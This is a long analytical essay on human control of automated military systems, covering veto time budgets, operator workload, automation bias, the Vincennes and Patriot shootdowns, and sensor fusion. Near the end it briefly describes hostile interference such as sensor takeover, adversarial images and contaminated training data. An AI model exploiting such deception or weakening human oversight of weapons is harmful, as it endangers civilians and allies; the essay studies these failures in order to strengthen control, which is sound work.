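Some tasks leave so little time that it hardly matters how good the operator is. Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that a ship's radar detects a missile 45 kilometres away that is flying at 900 metres per second. It will arrive in 50 seconds. The system needs 6 seconds to establish a track, and an interceptor needs 14 seconds to reach the missile. The time left for a decision is

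45,000 ÷ 900 − 6 − 14 = 30 seconds.

If the operator needs 20 seconds to examine a target and approve the shot, she can approve only one in the 30 seconds available. Approving shots at four missiles that arrive together would take her 80 seconds, and she would finish the second approval ten seconds after the last useful moment to launch. She has 30 seconds only if the interceptor can meet the missile right at the ship. To meet it 4.5 kilometres out, she would have 25.

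The navy could assign more operators. Four of them could approve four shots in the same 20 seconds, with 10 seconds to agree on who takes which missile. But nobody can approve two shots in 30 seconds, so each additional missile requires another operator. The navy could also try to detect the missiles earlier. One operator needs 100 seconds to deal with four missiles, so the navy would have to detect them at 90 kilometres, plus 18 kilometres for each additional missile. If the missiles fly low, the ship's own radar cannot detect them that far past the horizon, so the navy would need an aircraft or another sensor farther out.

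The two remedies work much better together. If two operators handle two missiles each, they need 60 seconds, which requires detection at 54 kilometres, only 9 kilometres beyond the ship's current range.

| Remedy | Four missiles | Eight missiles |
|---|---|---|
| More operators, detection at 45 km | 4 operators | 8 operators |
| Earlier detection, one operator | 90 km | 162 km |
| Two operators and earlier detection | 54 km | 90 km |
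| Authority given in advance | No approval of single shots | No approval of single shots |

A navy could also ask the operator to hurry, but she would then have 7.5 seconds to approve each of the four shots, and her approval would probably be a formality.

The remaining remedy is to authorise fire in advance, within limits of place, time and target type, and let the operator veto it. The captain might permit automatic fire for ten minutes, in the sector facing the enemy coast, at objects that approach faster than 600 metres per second. No airliner flies that fast, so this minimum speed protects passengers better than a veto would. It also lets the software handle the fast, fairly unambiguous targets and leaves the operator the doubtful ones, which allow more time for thought. A missile flying at 300 metres per second is easier to confuse with an aircraft, but if the radar detects it at the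 same distance, the operator has 130 seconds, enough to examine six such missiles one by one.

Friendly jets and missiles can also exceed 600 metres per second, so even with a limit on speed, captains have to know what else will be in the sector.

### When a veto is too short to use

In his 2024 essay, Koch accepts this kind of arrangement because some combat decisions have to be automatic, provided that people have consciously decided beforehand on the system's technical design and its use in operations. These people include more than the operator in the cockpit, and they have to take responsibility for their decision. They weigh consequences and moral character when they set the system's parameters, because nobody has time for that during the attack. The operator can still overrule the system, but Koch does not specify how much time this requires.

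One objection is that a veto gives the operator no control if she has too little time to use it, and the time budget supports this. If the system waits until the last useful moment to launch, she has 30 seconds to veto, enough to examine one of four missiles. The other three interceptors launch because she has not looked at their targets, so she has hardly decided to launch them. If the navy also wants time for a second shot after a miss, and each interceptor needs 14 seconds, the first has to leave within 22 seconds of detection. That leaves 16 seconds for a veto, less than she needs to examine even one target.

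Bainbridge concluded that industrial failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. She also noted that a plant can sometimes shut down, whereas an aircraft in flight cannot. A ship under attack is more like the aircraft, because both firing and holding fire can kill people. By her reasoning, the limits set in advance must be good enough without the veto, and a navy must not count the veto as a safeguard when it calculates the risk.

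This objection only partly defeats Koch's position, because most of the control he describes lies in the earlier decision. Even so, a ministry could satisfy his wording with a stop button that no one can press in time. A designer should measure how long operators take to notice a problem, judge it and stop the weapon, and compare the slow cases with the time available. If the slow cases take longer than that, the system is working at level 7, even if its manual says otherwise.

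The power to overrule would be more useful if the operator could use it earlier, on the automatic mode as a whole. Suppose a friendly pilot with a damaged transponder radios that he is about to cross the sector at high speed. The software lacks this information, but the operator can close the sector to automatic fire before any track appears. The power would also be more useful if she kept control of the interceptor after launch. Koch suggests asking whether fire-and-forget weapons, which nobody can recall, should give way to weapons that people can use responsibly until the final effect. If the operator could abort the interceptor in flight, she would have its 14 seconds of flight as well as her original 16, and 30 seconds would again be enough to judge one target properly.

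### Team patterns from TNO

Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO have tried to find a better role for people than last-second safeguard. Van Diggelen (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, distinguishes prior control, in which people make the moral decisions before a problem occurs, from real-time control, in which they make them shortly before or during it. Several people can share control over a longer period. He argues that keeping a human in or on the loop may help, but burdens that person with the dull work of acting as a failsafe.

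His alternative is the team design pattern, a reusable solution to a recurring problem in collaboration between people and machines. In the mixed control pattern, the machine does the tasks that involve no moral decision, and the human takes over when they notice that a situation involves one. In the village, a commander who sees children near the vehicle can stop the process and think. This seems reasonable, but it depends on the human noticing, and Bainbridge's monitors were bad at that. Van Diggelen also describes a limited form of machine morality that could close this gap, in which software only recognises morally sensitive situations and leaves the decision to people. On the ship, it would direct the operator's one usable veto to the most doubtful of the four targets, but it would not help with a target that the software wrongly classifies as clear.

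In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues use such patterns to explore how to allocate functions. They also sort methods of control by how long a person's intervention takes to affect the system's behaviour: less than ten seconds, up to a day, or longer. In play-based delegation, which belongs to the middle group, a person calls up a prepared routine, such as searching an area, much as a coach calls a play. Adaptive automation works within seconds, changing how much the machine does based on the situation and the operator's workload.

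Play-based delegation suits authority given in advance, because the captain can rehearse the routine and knows what she is switching on. Adaptive automation is riskier, although it looks ideal for the missile attack. The system could ask the operator for approval when there is a single missile, and switch to firing unless she vetoes it when there are four. An operator who misses the switch may believe that the system still needs her approval for every shot, when it will now fire if she does nothing. A designer who uses adaptive automation should let the captain set the condition for the switch beforehand, and have the system announce the switch so clearly that the crew cannot miss it.

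Heijnen and colleagues apply their approach to a fictional base in a city. Attackers drive cars full of explosives towards the gate and accelerate at the last moment, leaving the guards very little time. The commander has authorised rapid-fire guns that can shoot automatically within a defined zone after a guard has given orders in advance. Space is so tight that the base's own staff cannot always stay out of the zone, and the guard may misidentify a car. Restricting where the guns can fire therefore protects people much less here than at sea. Elsewhere, the researchers list a fence around an AI system's workplace as a method of control. At the gate, a simple barrier that slowed every car could give the guards more time, just as earlier detection does for the ship.

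They also write that there is a lack of methods to support the step between developing a system and using it, when someone has to adapt it to the particular mission, for example by setting its operating limits. This gap affects Koch's proposal, which places most of the moral decisions in that step. If a captain sets the sector and the speed limit in a hurry, on a screen that does not show her which aircraft they would cover, she gives her authority in advance without really knowing what she is authorising.

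### Building the commander's intent into the algorithm

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that human control comes far too late if it consists of approval or a veto at the moment of a strike. By then, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the human few real choices. The argument is good, and it also applies to the ship, where the software chooses which missile the operator sees first. Approving every intermediate step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive, so Annett and Giordano propose translating the commander's intent for an operation into constraints and weights that guide the system throughout.

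Their model borrows from signal processing to represent a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(ƒ), much as an engineer splits a sound into low and high tones. The low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(ƒ), strengthens or weakens each part, as an equaliser does with music, to produce the system's final behaviour, S(ƒ). The commander would exercise authority mainly by setting W(ƒ) before the mission.

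The analogy is less helpful than it looks, because how fast something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. A passenger aircraft that turns into the sector is a sudden local event, so it affects the system's behaviour at high frequencies. A filter that weakened those frequencies to keep the system on its mission could suppress the reaction that should stop the shot. Annett and Giordano allow the weights to vary with context, but the weighting then depends on how the software recognises the context, which they do not explain. They report no tests, and they use S(ƒ) for the resulting behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the caption of their diagram.

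A weight is also a poor way to express a prohibition. Even if the software gives civilian aircraft a heavy weight, an urgent enough threat can outweigh it. A fixed limit holds whatever the threat. Annett and Giordano include constraints alongside the weights, and for a weapon the constraints should probably come first. Weights are better for choosing among permitted actions, such as which of two interceptors to use. The captain's limit of 600 metres per second is crude by comparison, but she can read it, and a tester can check it by flying a simulated airliner through the sector.

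## Designing automation that people can master under stress

The time budget for the missile attack assumed that an operator needs 20 seconds to examine a target. That may be enough in a quiet exercise, but on the third night of an attack, after a hit on the ship next to hers, she may need 40 seconds, or she may stop examining targets and approve whatever comes up. Koch's first task, mental and emotional mastery, is about this difference, which engineers must define in measurable terms before they can work with it.

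Workload is easier to measure than attention or working memory, because a designer can time what share of a task an operator spends busy. Measuring attention requires an eye tracker, or a tester who changes something at the edge of the screen and waits for the operator to notice. Working memory holds only a few items, so a designer can estimate the load on it by counting the track numbers, altitudes and unfinished tasks that the operator must remember because the screen does not show them.

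Trust can also be measured. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (European Defence Agency, 2025) defines calibrated trust as trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. If the software labels vehicles well in clear air and badly in dust, an operator who accepts its labels equally readily in both has poorly calibrated trust, even if she is right most of the time. The paper illustrates this with a fictional drone operator facing armoured vehicles that kick up dust clouds. She can steer the drone by hand and risk losing the signal to jamming, or let the drone's AI finish the attack. She has no estimate of how likely the AI is to hit this target in this dust. After the signal drops, she cannot call off the attack or tell whether it is still under way.

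Fear, fatigue and moral strain are harder to measure. A navy can record hours of sleep and track error rates over a shift, but it cannot tell from a pulse rate whether a sailor is afraid or has just run up a ladder. Moral strain may build up over months. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, notes that drone pilots over Afghanistan often suffered high workloads and moral distress, even though others had chosen the targets. Designers will miss that strain if they study only the minutes around an attack, and commanders will miss it if they never ask what their crews have been seeing.

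### What fear does to a decision

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that fear narrows attention. A frightened person concentrates on the signals that seem most important and misses the others. This can help if those signals are the right ones, but it is dangerous when the person's first interpretation is wrong, because the evidence against it tends to be among the signals they miss.

Fear also makes people decide too early. In *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), Giora Keinan had students solve choice problems on a computer and threatened some of them with electric shocks. Although there was no time limit, the threatened students were more likely to answer before they had considered every alternative, and they went through the alternatives in a less orderly way. More time may therefore not be enough for an operator who is afraid, though it helps one who is only rushed.

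When working memory fails under time pressure, crews in a warship's combat centre confuse track numbers, remember a climbing aircraft as a descending one, and keep their first assessment of a threat after new information has contradicted it.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over from the laboratory to combat. Experimenters can threaten students with a shock but not with death, and their sessions are short. Combat can go on for weeks, and the people in it may have lost friends. But soldiers have trained for combat and work in teams that can catch a member's mistake. The laboratory effects probably hold in the same direction, but designers should not assume they are the same size. Koch wants his demonstrator to let officers search for the same vehicles with and without AI, under stress that is as realistic as possible. Designers would learn more from that comparison than from another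 experiment with students, although officers in a simulator will not fear for their lives.

### Twenty recommendations an hour

A designer can calculate part of an operator's workload before simulator trials begin. In a hypothetical case, software sends one operator 20 recommendations an hour, and she takes an average of 2 minutes to check each. Checking them keeps her busy for 40 minutes of every hour, or 67% of the time, which sounds comfortable.

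Recommendations do not arrive neatly every three minutes, however. The simplest model of a queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, assumes that cases arrive at random and that checking times vary randomly around their average. The average time from a case's arrival to the decision is then

60 ÷ (cases she can check per hour − cases that arrive per hour) minutes.

She can check 30 cases an hour, so when 20 arrive an hour, a case takes 60 ÷ (30 − 20) = 6 minutes, and she spends only 2 of those on the check.

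| Recommendations per hour | Operator busy | Average time to decision | Cases that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 72% |
| 40 | Always | Keeps growing | Nearly all, in the end |

Adding eight recommendations an hour makes the average case take five times as long. Even at the lower rate, if the suspected air-defence vehicle at the village drives off after ten minutes, the operator will be too late for about one such vehicle in five. At 40 recommendations an hour, she falls ten cases further behind every hour.

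The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes one operator who takes cases in order, never tires or takes a break, and keeps the same average pace however long the queue gets. It also assumes a long period of steady arrivals, whereas targets in a battle come in bursts, which makes waits longer. If every check took exactly 2 minutes, the wait before a check would halve, and at 28 cases an hour each case would take 16 minutes on average instead of 30. Adding a second operator who shares the queue helps far more, cutting the 30 minutes to less than 3. Few other purchases would improve a crew's judgement as much, although armed forces often buy automation to reduce the number of operators.

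Overloaded operators usually check faster instead of letting the queue keep growing as in the bottom row of the table. An operator who receives 40 recommendations an hour and cuts each check to one minute is busy 67% of the time again, and the average case takes 3 minutes including the wait, half as long as when she checked properly. A commander who looks only at delays would think the crew had improved. Other signs of overload are approvals in batches, several within a few seconds of each other, and a falling share of rejections. Fewer rejections could also mean that the software has improved, and the way to find out is to plant errors and see whether operators catch them.

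### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later, the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board (*Reconstructing Combat Decisions*).

The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines a long-range radar with computers and displays, recorded the flight correctly, but the crew took the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that traces how this happened. A sailor queried the aircraft's transponder with a device that picks up replies from a set distance. He had set it to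 the airport's distance, and the setting did not follow the aircraft as it flew off, so the device may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The reply matched a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and the sailor announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the label.

The captain, Will Rogers, had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, according to the investigators' report in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A crew member began to report that the aircraft was losing altitude 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided. Three others on watch agreed with the crew member, though perhaps not independently. The aircraft was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired.

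The display made this mistake easier to make. Crowe suggested showing on the large shared screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and he recommended more "human engineering" of the displays. Without that indication, someone has to compare successive altitude readings and remember which came first, which people do badly under time pressure.

Training also contributed. A former captain of an Aegis cruiser said in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* that the Navy had been preoccupied with a world war against the Soviet Union and had not prepared sailors for the Persian Gulf, where attackers mixed with commercial traffic. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changes the assessment of a target just before firing, such as a report that an aircraft is descending.

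Doctrine had largely determined how the crew would treat the airliner before it took off. After Iraqi missiles struck the frigate Stark in 1987, the Navy revised its rules of engagement and stressed that captains did not have to wait until somebody shot at them. The crew first classified the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe thought the team would probably have acted the same way if nobody had labeled it an F-14.

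The investigators wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the crew had fought for the first time that morning. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots made the ship heel over. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that other Navy ships had also prepared to fire at aircraft before identifying them as civilian just in time. It seems unlikely that all of those crews were unusually nervous.

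Crowe argued that none of the errors decided the outcome, since the aircraft was still closing in, did not answer warnings and had left a military airfield. He was not a neutral judge, because soon after the attack he had told the public that the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists both statements among those the investigation contradicted. If he was right about the errors, an arrow on the screen would not have been enough to save the airliner. Someone would also have had to change the rule that made an unknown aircraft hostile by default.

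According to Crowe's review, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and this remained a matter for human judgement. The crew's error was therefore to misread good data, not to overrule good advice, which is a problem of displays and teamwork more than of distrust. A common but mistaken retelling, which appears in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), is that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this.

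### The Patriot batteries

Fifteen years later, people died because a crew accepted a machine's mistake. The Patriot, a US Army ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can work automatically or semi-automatically (engineering psychologist John Hawley for CNAS, an American think tank, 2017). In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, another battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not shoot it down. About a week after that, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot (sequence from SpaceNews, *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*).

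The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of engagements struck friendly aircraft and said the Army considered this unacceptable. The percentage is based on very few cases. Patriots shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles, so two aircraft among eleven targets would be enough to produce 18%.

According to Aviation Week, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and said the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within its procedures and rules of engagement. If this is all true, the most worrying part of the case is that the procedures were bad, since the crew followed them and still killed two allies.

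The Defense Science Board (2005), an expert panel, concluded that the Patriot batteries had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets, as SpaceNews reported. It also found that the systems for identifying aircraft worked poorly and that the Patriot could not combine its own radar data with data from other sensors. According to MIT Technology Review, the panel described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said operators had been trained to trust the system. The problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the panel, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

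| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Display and sensors | No clear sign of climb or descent; transponder device still set to the airport | Poor identification; no merging with other sensors |
| Training | For all-out war, with little civil traffic | To trust the system |
| Doctrine | Unknown aircraft assumed hostile; captains need not wait for an attack | Largely automatic operation |
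| Stress | First combat, several threats at once, under four minutes | Tornado crew's killers believed themselves under attack |

The two cases call for different remedies. More human judgement might have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew exercised too little of it. The Vincennes crew made judgements constantly, and a display that interpreted more of the data for them might have helped. But the two cases share a cause. Engineers had designed Aegis for all-out war, and the Patriot's automatic protocol made most sense against a heavy missile attack, but the crews used both systems in crowded skies where most aircraft were harmless.

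### Who follows a machine that is wrong

The Patriot operators had learned to trust the system, but people also trust automation without being told to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not report. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

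People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice in about 20% of cases. The rate rose to 25% among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the familiar pattern in which beginners are overconfident. That is plausible, but they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these percentages measure how readily people follow advice, not how often it misleads them. People who had done badly in the practice rounds also followed the AI more, which is sensible for people who are bad at recognising aircraft.

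Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, skill in the practice rounds and knowledge of AI. This result is encouraging for armies, and the study is among the few direct tests of this kind with military participants. However, the cadets differ from the public in many ways and took the test three years later, so the study does not show that military training made the difference.

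Kahn and colleagues also report what they call algorithm aversion, with both groups rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably far too high. The cadets' count of 516 trials almost exactly matches the total for all easier rounds with AI advice, which works out to 236 cadets times five rounds each, 44% of them with an AI. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

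Another of their results deserves more attention from people who buy such systems. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" as when testing was said to be still going on. The experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a label rather than to a difference in reliability. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on the label would be reasonable in service if it were true, but a manufacturer's claim about testing could mislead a well-trained officer as easily as anyone else.

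No lives depended on the cadets' answers to the survey, which took about 12 minutes and earned them a tiny amount of course credit. The survey also did not test whether people overlook threats that the machine fails to report. Kahn and colleagues note from an earlier review that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so this side of automation bias may matter more as software improves. The adviser in the survey gave only a verdict of friendly or hostile. A language model would add fluent reasons, which might persuade a cadet who would resist the verdict alone.

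### Whether explanations help

Koch wants the machine's findings to be explainable and soldiers to weigh its recommendations before confirming them, but these aims can conflict. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite evidence that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

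One reason may be that an explanation looks like evidence that somebody has already checked the answer. If software highlights part of a vehicle as a radar mast, the commander sees a mast, even if it is a ladder. An explanation is more useful if it helps people find mistakes faster. If software wrongly labels an aircraft "descending", showing its last five altitudes in a row beside the label would let an officer see in a second or two that it is climbing. A paragraph about the aircraft's threatening behaviour would take longer to read and would probably frighten the officer more.

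Making people think for themselves seems to reduce over-reliance on AI more than explaining its suggestions does. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with plain explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a navy that chooses interfaces by crew preference may end up with less effective ones.

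### Design choices and what they cost

Forcing a first judgement fits what Koch calls reflective assistance, functions that make an operator examine a machine's finding before accepting it. In the queue example, suppose a first judgement adds 30 seconds to each 2-minute check. At 20 recommendations an hour, the average case then takes 15 minutes instead of 6, including time spent waiting in the queue. That delay is acceptable for a fixed target such as a bridge, but not for most vehicles, and certainly not for a missile.

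People can still follow wrong advice after making a first judgement of their own. Everyone in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before seeing the advice, and the public still followed wrong advice in 18% of cases. A first judgement is more useful if the person has information of her own. *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, argues that oversight may be an illusion if the human relies on the same inputs as the machine. A commander who first judges a picture that the software has already cropped and sharpened has not judged independently, so the designer should show her the raw image, or preferably one from another sensor.

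Ranking alerts helps a busy operator with urgent cases. In the earlier example of 28 recommendations an hour, suppose that seven are urgent and that she drops everything else for them. On average, the urgent ones then take less than 3 minutes, but the other 21 take 39 minutes, up from 30, and some of those may be urgent cases that the software has ranked wrongly. A designer can limit the damage by moving cases up as they get older and by letting the crew see the bottom of the list. An operator whose attention has narrowed is unlikely to look there, so someone else should be assigned to check it.

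Slowing some approvals makes sense where a mistake is irreversible and the target will still be there after the delay. The software could hold back an attack for 30 seconds if only one sensor supports the target's label, or until a second person has confirmed a report that changed the crew's assessment. On the Vincennes, that second person would have had 20 to 30 seconds to check the altitude, which is enough time to read a number if he has no other task. Delaying every approval would be much worse than delaying a few, because crews would learn to click before checking and think about something else while they wait.

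Rotating crews reduces fatigue and limits how much killing any one person has to watch. But it requires more trained people and exposes more of them to some of the strain of watching it. Each shift change also adds risk, which is why the operators Bainbridge described came in early. With four-hour shifts, a 15-minute overlap adds an hour and a half of work per post each day. That is a small burden compared with the risk that an operator takes over in the middle of an attack without knowing that the fast contact in the north is a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

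### Missions to refuse or limit

Koch asks for automation that lets people master "each situation", which no interface can do. Some attacks are too fast, some evidence is too poor, and some people will break down after a week without sleep whatever is on the screen. No system can meet the requirement if it is absolute, but if it only means that engineers should do their best, every system meets it.

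Koch's own text contains the start of a reply. He calls the military use of technically uncontrollable technology "immoral per se", which implies that a force must sometimes do without it. The same reasoning can apply to situations as well as machines. When a crew cannot master the load, the force has to change the mission, for example by attacking fewer targets, keeping automatic fire away from civil air routes or not going at all. Crowe observed that Aegis loses much of its advantage close to an airfield, because its long-range radar can no longer give the crew more time. A navy that took this seriously would have kept the Vincennes farther out or arranged for airliners to stay on the ground during a fight, though merchant ships might have gone without protection.

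The reply works less well in defence. The crew of a ship under attack cannot refuse the situation and will use whatever the ship has. The navy can still decide beforehand where to send the ship, how many operators to put aboard, and what limits to set on automatic fire. If it decides badly, the crew may have no good choice left, and it would be unfair to expect a better interface to provide one.

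Attacks that a force chooses to make are different, because it can usually wait. The commander should set the limit on recommendations in advance, since overworked operators will find it hard to notice that their checks have become worthless. With the invented figures, a commander who accepts that one case in five takes longer than ten minutes can allow each operator 20 recommendations an hour. If the software produces 28 in an hour, eight lapse unless a second operator is free, even though some may identify real air-defence vehicles.

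## Giving decision-makers better information than their opponent

An operator who takes on fewer targets has more time for each, but the extra time does not help much if the information on her screen is wrong. Information superiority means having more accurate, timely and relevant information than the opponent for the decision at hand. At the village, the commander needs to know whether the vehicle belongs to an air-defence unit, and its crew needs to know whether anyone has spotted it. Even a thousand hours of video would leave the commander worse informed than a crew with one lookout on the church tower if the video showed the wrong road.

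The idea became popular in the late 1990s, when the US vice admiral Arthur Cebrowski and the analyst John Garstka promoted "network-centric warfare". They expected that a force linking its sensors, commanders and weapons would share one picture of the battlefield and act on it faster than an enemy whose units saw only their own surroundings. Koch's institute worked on a similar problem, and he told Dickmann that one of its early questions was how to network different radars to produce a common air picture and offer ways of responding to it.

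### Whether superiority is a moral duty

In the Ethics and Armed Forces interview *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, Koch and Ansgar Rieks, a retired general and former deputy chief of the German Air Force, defend superior technology on moral grounds. Rieks says that potential enemies already use AI, which gives them faster decisions and an excellent overview. If Germany banned it, he says, he would have fully met his responsibility but would "lose every conflict". He also thinks that precise sensors and weapons let soldiers meet ethical criteria better than in the past. He argues that the machine's help allows people to stay in the loop, in reply to critics who want to do without AI because humans cannot keep up with it. Koch concludes that anyone who does without superior technologies gives up the ability to act responsibly.

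This is partly right, since more accurate information can save lives, but it doesn't have to be better than the opponent's to do so. If a better camera shows the commander that the vehicle at the village is a lorry with a ladder on its roof, the driver lives, even if the enemy's camera is better still. Without the camera, she has to risk either the driver or the pilots, and good intentions will not help her judge which danger is greater.

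A force can also gain superiority by making the enemy's information worse, for example by jamming its radars or faking signals. Koch notes that the ability to detect deception also helps a force deceive enemy systems. Such methods are often lawful and sensible, but they can endanger civilians, because an enemy crew that can no longer tell an airliner from a bomber may shoot at both. The moral argument therefore supports improving one's own information much more than it supports superiority itself.

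Both sides can improve their information, but they cannot both know more than the other. If responsible action required superior information, at least one side in every war would be incapable of it, however careful it was. The law instead requires feasible precautions from strong and weak forces alike, and a commander who cannot identify the vehicle can still hold fire. Koch could answer that pilots may die if the commander holds fire, and that a force that always holds fire will lose to an aggressor. That is a good reason to buy better sensors, but it doesn't show that a poorly equipped force acts irresponsibly.

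Better information may also lead a force to attack more often, and so to hit more wrong targets even as its error rate falls. Suppose a force carries out 100 attacks a month and hits the wrong target in 10% of them. New sensors halve the error rate but find so many more targets that the force now carries out 300 attacks a month. It then hits 15 wrong targets a month instead of 10.

Koch had long believed that modern algorithms would partly clear the fog of war and allow forces to reach their goals with surgical precision. He acknowledges that the war in Ukraine surprised him, because the "transparent battlefield" there is lethal. This counts against a simple version of his view, and he takes it as a reason to design technology responsibly. It may also mean that when both sides can see almost everything, good information gives neither superiority and makes it deadly for anyone to move.

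An engineer who cannot guarantee superiority can still guarantee that the system identifies a given type of vehicle from a given distance with a known error rate, in rain and under a stated amount of jamming. A contract should specify this kind of performance. The ministry can treat superiority as an aim and use its intelligence about the enemy to check, every year or so, whether the specified performance is still enough.

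### How sensor fusion builds the picture

Sensor fusion combines observations from several sources with background knowledge to produce one estimate. Koch's 2020 paper describes an experimental system that uses it to find a person carrying radioactive material through a crowd. The system needs both radiation detectors and cameras, because the detectors react when the material passes but can't identify who is carrying it, and cameras can't detect radiation. The software uses the cameras to track everyone's path, then compares the paths with the detectors' readings over time until it finds the person whose path matches.

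Koch distinguishes five levels at which a fusion system works. The first is the raw signals at the village, such as light reaching the camera and radar pulses reaching the radio receiver. At the second level, software cleans up these signals and extracts, say, a truck-shaped outline and the direction the pulses came from. At the third, it estimates the position, speed and type of individual objects. The fourth covers how objects relate to each other, such as whether the truck always stays close to a command vehicle. The fifth covers the mission, such as whether the truck's missiles can reach the pilots' route.

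A mistake at the level of objects is especially dangerous because everything at the higher levels builds on it. The software has to decide whether the outline and the pulses belong to the same vehicle. If it assigns the pulses to the wrong one, a harmless lorry is recorded as carrying a radar, and the finished picture may still look perfectly consistent.

Koch combines two kinds of algorithms. Data-driven algorithms, such as neural networks, learn from labelled examples and are good at recognising what an image shows. He calls neural networks "greedy, brittle, and opaque", because they need a lot of data, small changes can mislead them, and their outputs come without reasons. Model-based algorithms calculate with explicit knowledge about the world and its uncertainties, and he wants them to enclose the data-driven ones. For instance, if a network reports the same truck-mounted launcher at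 two points four kilometres apart within a minute, a simple model of how fast trucks drive can reject one of the reports, since the truck would have had to travel at least 240 kilometres per hour.

### Four weaknesses and artificial self-criticism

Koch lists four weaknesses of such systems in his 2022 paper. The first is corrupted data, which can come from faulty sensors, programming errors or misused training data. It can also come from data incest, where a network counts one observation several times because it arrives by different routes. If one drone reports the launcher and three others pass the report on, the commander may believe she has four sources. Koch told Dickmann in 2026 that training data are scarce in defence and that models get worse unless engineers keep retraining them. He also wants safeguards against contaminated data, which seem more necessary because each retraining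 is another chance for false examples to get in.

Fusion software also produces artefacts, which are objects in the picture that do not exist, and has blind spots, where it fails to show something real. Blind spots are harder to notice because an empty area on the map may mean either that there is no launcher or that no sensor has looked there. A commander who cannot tell the difference may send the pilots through it.

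The third weakness is hostile interference. An enemy may take over a sensor and feed false data into the network, or mislead the software from outside. Koch cites an experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, yet a well-trained neural network classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. The researchers could alter the digital image directly. Doing the same to a truck in a field is harder, but an enemy has more time and money than most researchers.

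The last weakness, which affects all automated systems, is that people use them for unsuitable tasks, ignore them when they would help, or trust them blindly. Blind trust is part of the automation bias that the aircraft experiments measured.

Koch wants the system to detect such deficits and compensate for them, which he calls "Artificial Self-criticism". The software might compare its sensors, raise an alarm when their readings scatter more than its statistical model allows, or lower its stated certainty when an image is unlike its training data. Rieks similarly wants the AI to indicate how safe it considers the situation. These measures would help with ordinary faults. But the network that misidentified an image as a gibbon also did so with high certainty, so a high certainty on the screen is weak evidence when someone is trying to deceive the system. Comparing sensors also does not help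 if the enemy controls all of them, or if there is only one.

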